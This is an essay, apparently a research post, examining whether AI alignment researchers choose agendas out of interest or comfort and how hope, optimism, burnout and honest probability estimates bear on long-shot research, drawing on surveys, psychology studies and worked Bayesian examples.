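Moonshots suit people who like elegant mathematics and complete solutions, and who would rather stay out of politics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, asks them to pick a problem "whose language already feels like home". Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay on slowing AI down lists some less admirable reasons why people concerned about AI avoid that approach. One is that working out how to make a mind from mathematics is fascinating, while campaigning against other people's work feels hostile. Another is that someone who expects AI to bring very long lives may dread dying just before it arrives. Grace drew the list from conversations and her own impressions, and it concerns AI safety in general.

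*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post, argues that safety research could help reckless labs take the lead. In the comments, one reader feared that many people do technical work out of personal interest and not because it is the best way to reduce the risk. Another thought that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, attracts "nerds and technical folks" who may underestimate policy work. Neither offered evidence, and the first had only skimmed the post.

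People can choose work they enjoy without engaging in motivated reasoning. A logician might say that proofs are a long shot, but that she is good at them and would be a poor lobbyist, and she may be right. Her reasoning becomes motivated if enjoying the work leads her to overestimate its chance of success.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, makes the opposite accusation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tackles a hard problem, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob picks an easier problem and produces some modest results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, he argues, most of the field ends up working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter.

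A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier. She then finds an excuse, such as the hope that future AI will deal with the hard part. Wentworth also imagines the head of an AI company who consults two experts on safety. One expert's theory implies that the company should stop racing. The other's can be read as permission to continue, and the company adopts it.

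Only Carol and perhaps the executive are deceiving themselves. The field can drift towards easy work even if Alice and Bob are both entirely honest. The same process could fill a moonshot with optimists, because theorists who lose faith in a theory tend to stop working on it. So even if convenient beliefs are common in a field, that is only weak evidence about why any one member holds them.

Companies' publications fit Wentworth's account fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. Only two belonged to the category that includes guaranteed safe AI, agent foundations and brain emulation. But companies might choose feedback simply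 because it works on their current models, and the count leaves out unpublished research. Commercial convenience also doesn't explain everything. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to build deliberately misaligned models for study, partly because the results might invite regulation, but Anthropic has since published a good deal of embarrassing research on its own models.

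Wentworth and the two readers of the 2026 post all blame recruitment through effective altruism, but the readers think it brings in people too technical to value policy, while Wentworth thinks its student clubs bring in people who aren't technical enough. He would rather recruit physicists. A later reviewer of his essay attributed most of his complaint to a difference in taste, since Wentworth likes approaches that resemble physics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, answered Wentworth with a parody, which appears among the replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*. It reuses Wentworth's story about the executive, replacing him with a researcher called John who must either engage carefully with other people's work or dismiss it provocatively. John dismisses it, perhaps to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding.

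Supporters of a pause have motives too, including commercial ones if Sacks is right about Amodei. A campaign group that depends on donations has a reason to believe the danger is large, and anyone who has predicted disaster for twenty years would find it painful to be wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer. If the case for doom can't be tested, as their title suggests, people could keep believing it for almost any reason. But the three wrote for Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they presumably want those critics to be wrong.

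### Evidence about the researchers

Hardly anyone seems to have asked alignment researchers why they chose one agenda over another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with experts, but the interviews were about strategy. A comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentions a survey of 70 people about the arguments for AI risk, but that topic relates to joining the field rather than choosing an agenda within it.

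*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviews with 17, about what stops them from doing studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 on average and lack of money 2.3, while simply preferring not to do such studies scored 1.3. Taste and status came up more in the interviews. Some researchers disliked how messy human data is, and one theorist feared losing standing among colleagues. Another interviewee described someone in almost exactly Bob's situation: this person ran large human studies but longed to return to computer benchmarks, which give a good result in a few months. Still, the survey was about methods rather than research agendas, and people may not notice or admit their less flattering motives.

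AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* is evidence against the idea that researchers are comforted. The alignment researchers surveyed generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. (AE Studio promotes neglected approaches, so the second finding supports its position.) Researchers with this view may still have too much faith in their own work, but they are not taking comfort from a belief that the problem is nearly solved.

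The most direct evidence of wishful thinking comes from a puzzle game. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope*, Raymond Arnold describes asking three junior alignment researchers to plan the whole solution to a level before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a 70 per cent chance. The plans failed. They tried again with new assumptions and much the same confidence, and one of them eventually went down to 60 per cent. All nine predictions were wrong. If the stated chances had been accurate and independent, the probability of that would have been about

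0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000.

The mistake was to believe something because the plan needed it to be true. A commenter on Wentworth's essay described a similar reaction to MIRI's pessimism: people reason that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is wrong. But three people are a very small sample, and other bright young people did about as badly when Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic AI safety researchers did better. The game shows how easily people adopt convenient beliefs, but not that alignment researchers do so more than anyone else, or that moonshots attract those who do.

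On this evidence, interest influences what people work on, as it does in most sciences. The evidence that they choose an agenda for comfort is much weaker, for both moonshots and mainstream work.

### When a motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. If a researcher works on safety proofs because she hates politics, her proofs are no less valid, and anyone with a proof checker can confirm them. The same goes for an interpretability result from a well-paid employee of an AI company, if other people can repeat it.

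Researchers' motives matter when outsiders can't check their claims and have to rely on their judgement. A minister can't tell whether a world model leaves out something important, or whether today's training methods will work on superintelligence. One policy manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues worried that people trust AI companies' safety evidence because the companies have the best scientists, despite their commercial interest in making their models look robust.

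Some invented figures show how much a motive should count. Suppose one agenda in ten is worth funding, and an unbiased expert praises 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If this expert praises an agenda, the chance that it is good rises from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

or 31 per cent. An expert who badly wants agendas to succeed might praise 95 per cent of the good ones and 70 per cent of the bad ones. Praise from this expert raises the chance only to 13 per cent. The motive makes the praise nearly worthless, but it is no evidence against the agenda, because the chance never falls below the original 10 per cent.

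Criticism, however, is stronger evidence when it comes from the hopeful expert. The chance that an agenda is good falls to about 3 per cent if the unbiased expert rejects it, and to about 2 per cent if the hopeful expert does. People should therefore pay close attention when someone who believed in an agenda gives up on it.

### Telling comfort from conviction

A researcher can say in advance what result, by what date, would change her mind. The timing matters because, in experiments that Kunda reviewed, people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

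The prediction also has to be about the agenda. Omohundro's correct forecast about theorem proving, for example, is little evidence that proofs can make a laboratory safe. When a critic called guaranteed safe AI vaporware, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that nobody had promised significant projects in 2024, and that the projects ARIA and others were funding should serve as tests. That was a fair answer, but it didn't define failure, and ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment was much clearer, though the team lasted less than a year. Among those who want a slowdown, Amodei's warning about AI taking over the internet can be checked next autumn, although he said only that it "might" happen. Soares gave no date for the sharp left turn he predicts.

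Public bets make overconfidence expensive. Someone who gives an agenda a 20 per cent chance of meeting a stated goal should accept odds of five to one. Bets on extinction need a different arrangement, because nobody could collect the winnings. The sceptic pays at once, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. Yudkowsky took such a bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 and is due $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The sum is too small to prove much about either man's conviction, and a research grant or a salary from an AI company can easily outweigh it.

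One test is whether people have given something up. MIRI passes most clearly, since it dropped the theory it was known for without knowing whether its donors would keep supporting it. Dalrymple also stopped pursuing uploading. On the mainstream side, Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Leike left OpenAI, but he could pursue the same plan at Anthropic. These sacrifices are better evidence that people are sincere than that their judgement is good. Demski, for example, kept working on theory after losing a salary, which a person might do because the agenda is sound or just because they love it.

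Admitting a mistake is a cheaper version of the same test, and one that Dai thinks some supporters of a pause have failed.

Researchers should judge rival plans as strictly or as generously as their own, as Grace asked. Tegmark and Omohundro don't meet this standard when they call their plan the "only path", but Dalrymple and colleagues do with their mixed portfolio.

Wentworth argued better in the comments than in the essay. One reader compared him to the language researchers who long insisted that neural networks captured only the surface of language. In the replies, Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Mainstream researchers who dismiss theory because it gets no feedback from reality should likewise ask how much feedback about superintelligence they get from today's models.

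People who want a pause because alignment looks too difficult should be just as sceptical about a treaty that no government has agreed to. MIRI's leaders were that sceptical, including about their own policy work.

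## Does hope help or harm people who pursue long shots?

MIRI's leaders thought their policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they did it anyway. Whether they had hope depends on whether the word means an estimate of success, a reason to keep working, or a feeling of comfort. A theorist who gives her research a 2 per cent chance of success might work on it every day because success would matter so much, yet take no comfort from it. A colleague who gives it the same chance might find the idea so comforting that he stops asking what happens if it fails.

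### Hoping for something unlikely

Philosophers usually start by defining hope as wanting something and believing it possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all of them agree that people can hope for extremely improbable things, though some think such hope is rational only above a certain probability.

*How We Hope*, Stonestreet's review of the philosopher Adrienne Martin's book of the same name, recounts Martin's example of two cancer patients. Alan and Bess have run out of standard treatments and join a trial of a drug that has a 1 per cent chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1 per cent. Because both want a cure equally badly and have the same chance of one, the simple definition of hope can't explain why Bess seems to hope more. Martin argues that Bess treats the small chance as permission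 to let her wish for a cure guide what she does, such as making plans or staying cheerful. The evidence determines what probability she should believe, but how she uses that probability depends on her other aims.

Philip Pettit has a different theory, in which a hopeful person acts as if the chances were better than she believes. Martin objects that hopeful people usually take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. Her version suits moonshots better, because a researcher who acts as if a 2 per cent plan had a 50 per cent chance may hire too many people and neglect alternatives, even if she knows the true figure. Martin's critics reply that people sometimes can't help hoping even when they think they shouldn't, so estimating the odds honestly may not be enough to control hope.

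### Dignity and outs

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky jokingly announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", but his argument was serious. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so close to zero that doubling it would motivate nobody, so he suggested that people aim instead to die having made a better attempt.

He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance gives odds of 1 and a 67 per cent chance gives odds of about 2. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent therefore adds as much dignity as going from 50 to 67 per cent, although the second gain is about 170 times as large in percentage points. From any given starting point, plans that add more to the chance of survival still add more dignity, so the measure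 mainly changes how worthwhile a tiny improvement feels.

Yudkowsky also warned people not to assume that a clever scheme will work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. They rarely stop at one such assumption, he argued. Suppose a plan depends on four things, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081

or less than 1 per cent. No single assumption looks outrageous, but someone who makes all four is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. The figure improves if the assumptions support each other. If the first one being true raised each of the others to 60 per cent, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.6³, or about 6.5 per cent.

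The claim that everyone is doomed otherwise may also be wrong. If there is a 3 per cent chance of surviving in some way that nobody has thought of yet, a researcher who ignores it to pursue a plan that is 0.8 per cent likely to work gives up most of the hope of survival.

Yudkowsky went much further, writing that in an untested field like alignment, a scheme that at first seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working really has none. He compared alignment to rocketry, where surprises usually make the job harder, but gave no figures to support the claim. Lowering estimates that much would rule out every moonshot and most mainstream work.

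Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that could still save a losing player. Suppose a player is about to lose, and only two of the 40 cards left in the deck would win. A defensive move might delay defeat by a turn but make those two cards useless. Playing to your outs means choosing the move that wins if the next card is one of them, even though the chance is only 5 per cent.

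Ladish thought the two slogans recommended the same strategy, but found Yudkowsky's depressing because it suggested a patient who had stopped fighting. Like Yudkowsky, Ladish warned against betting on convenient but unlikely events, but saw nothing wrong with working on one necessary part of a plan while doubting that the other parts would be ready in time. A mathematician who improves proof checkers without expecting anyone to produce a good world model fits this description.

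Readers objected that a card player knows which cards are left, but nobody can list the ways alignment might be solved. People who play only to the outs they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed, for example by trying something reckless. One reader also expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to interfere with one another. Ladish had said that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs, which partly answers the first objection but makes the card game a less useful guide.

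### Daydreams and expectations

Martin counts both daydreaming and planning as things hopeful people do, but they may have opposite effects on effort. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished expectations, which are judgements that success is likely, from positive fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about it. They measured both and waited to see how people did. Each correlation below allows for the other kind of thinking:

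| People and follow-up | Measure of success | Correlation with expectations | Correlation with fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 German graduates, after two years | Job offers | 41% | −39% |
| 83 American students in love with someone they weren't dating, after five months | Starting a relationship | 55% | −23% |
| 117 American psychology students, after six weeks | Improvement in grades | 21% | −16% |
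| Hip-replacement patients, after two weeks | Movement of the new joint | 27% | −43% |

The graduates who daydreamed most happily about their careers also sent out fewer applications. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that people who enjoy success in their imagination feel less need to work for it and don't prepare for obstacles.

These studies can't show that daydreaming caused the failures, because people who daydream may differ in other ways. More than half of the original 83 graduates dropped out before the follow-up. Without adjustment for expectations, the correlation between fantasies and success was only −0.10 for both romance and grades.

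Later experiments give some support for a causal effect. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* reports that people prompted to have positive fantasies coped less well with everyday life than comparison groups. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) add that fantasies reduce effort at least when the goal is hard to reach, as it is for a moonshot. But both reviews come from Oettingen's own line of research, so they are not independent confirmation.

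Other psychologists think that imagining good events can help. *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* starts from earlier work suggesting that this makes people's goals seem more achievable to them. That might help someone who is too pessimistic about an ordinary goal, but it could lead a moonshot team to raise its estimate of success without any new evidence.

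Oettingen's remedy is to imagine the goal and then the main obstacle to it. According to *The Self-Regulation of Conformity*, this strengthens effort when people can overcome the obstacle. Researchers on a moonshot often don't know whether they can overcome theirs, but the exercise would at least make them name it.

### What extra optimism achieves

The people with high expectations in Oettingen and Mayer's studies may have done well because they had good reasons to expect success, such as a strong record. To find out what optimism does by itself, researchers have to make people more optimistic, choosing them at random.

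Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, gave people false feedback before a test. In most of the experiments, they told some people to expect a score of about 70 per cent and others about 30 per cent, whatever their ability. They also asked observers to predict how each group would do.

| Test | Optimistic group | Less optimistic group | Observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
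| Guessing people's ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding a hidden character in 12 crowded pictures | 5.6 found | 5.3 found | 8.1 and 6.1 found |

Chance could explain each of the differences in actual scores. In another maths experiment, the less optimistic group did better, probably because its members happened to be better at maths from the start. Observers consistently expected optimism to help far more than it did.

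Optimism did make people persist. In the picture search, the optimistic group searched for an average of 15 minutes and the other group for 12.4, although the extra time produced hardly any extra finds. Persistence could matter more in a ten-year research programme than in a short puzzle. The Psychologist, a British magazine, also cautions that the experiments don't show optimism to be useless as a general approach to life. But longer persistence is good only if the plan can work, because otherwise the optimist wastes more years on it.

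So researchers have little reason to inflate their estimates to do better work. Those who need encouragement to carry on can get it from the importance of the goal instead, as Bess does.

### Despair and burnout

Low estimates can still damage morale. Ladish spoke to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. *When Aspirations Exceed Expectations* links depression among students to aspiring to more than they expect to achieve. Anyone who works on a moonshot and judges its odds honestly is in that position, though students' disappointment over grades may be a poor guide to how researchers feel.

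In a recent survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 29 per cent had experienced hopelessness or depression and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving, according to *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* adds that 59 per cent reported burnout and 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work. It describes a newcomer who planned a major life change to join the field, burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career.

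The respondents chose to take part, so people with problems may be overrepresented. A commenter compared the results with similar ones from other studies, including one in which 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and doubted that AI safety was unusually harmful. Burnout was twice as common as hopelessness, which suggests that overwork may drive out more people than despair about the odds. A psychotherapist who treats people in the field likewise writes in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that their problems go well beyond a fear of doom.

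Resignations are hard to interpret. CNN Business' *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) quotes the former head of Anthropic's safeguards research, who left in February warning that "the world is in peril". Someone with no hope would have little reason to warn anybody, so a public resignation may mean the person still thinks others can act.

MIRI's history shows that people can keep working even when they think success is very unlikely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had partly burned himself out and was trying a little less hard. He also predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. But when the public proved more receptive than MIRI had expected, he joined MIRI's campaign. The public's interest was the kind of unexpected opportunity he had told people to be ready for. A group committed to believing in its original research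 might have missed it.

False optimism can keep people in a field, but it can also prevent them from noticing that a plan has failed. Suppose a team gives its plan a 10 per cent chance of working. It expects to reach its first milestone 80 per cent of the time if the plan is sound and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. If the team misses the milestone, the chance that the plan is sound falls to

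(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. After missing a second milestone with the same odds, it should be about 1 per cent. A cheerful team that still says 10 per cent owes its funders an explanation. The team might reasonably continue at 1 per cent, but it would now be a different bet from the one the funders accepted.

### Keeping the estimate separate

The simplest precaution is to write down what would count as success, and how likely it is, before a project begins and anybody's salary depends on it. The estimate should cover the whole plan as well as its parts, because a plan with four reasonable-looking parts can have less than a 1 per cent chance of success. Someone outside the team should make a separate estimate.

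The result of one long shot reveals almost nothing about calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. If a project with an estimated 2 per cent chance fails, the estimate may have been right or far too high. Forecasts of intermediate results are more informative. A team that gives each of 20 such results a 30 per cent chance should see about six of them happen. If only one does, the team should trust its estimate for the whole project less. Arnold's *Exercise* uses a puzzle game to practise this kind of forecasting, asking players to plan a level and anticipate surprises before they make a move.

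Teams can also decide in advance when to reconsider. Tenney and colleagues asked 80 people about characters such as Jane, who had a 65 per cent chance of succeeding with a business investment. Participants wanted Jane to be more optimistic when she needed motivation than when she had decisions to make. A research group could similarly work for six months without debating its odds every week, and without anyone having to believe an inflated number, then hold a review at which it has to update its written estimate.

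Funders and officials should hear the same estimate of the odds as the team. Yudkowsky rejected hiding bad odds to keep people calm, because if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say. Funders can make honesty easier by accepting low estimates, since applicants will inflate their chances if only confident proposals get money.

An official deciding whether to delay a law needs to know the chance that an alignment method will work before dangerous AI arrives. That may be much lower than the chance that it will ever work. A team might estimate a 20 per cent chance of producing a useful verification tool within three years and a 1 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe in time. If it reported only the first estimate, the official could easily think the team had a 20 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe in time.
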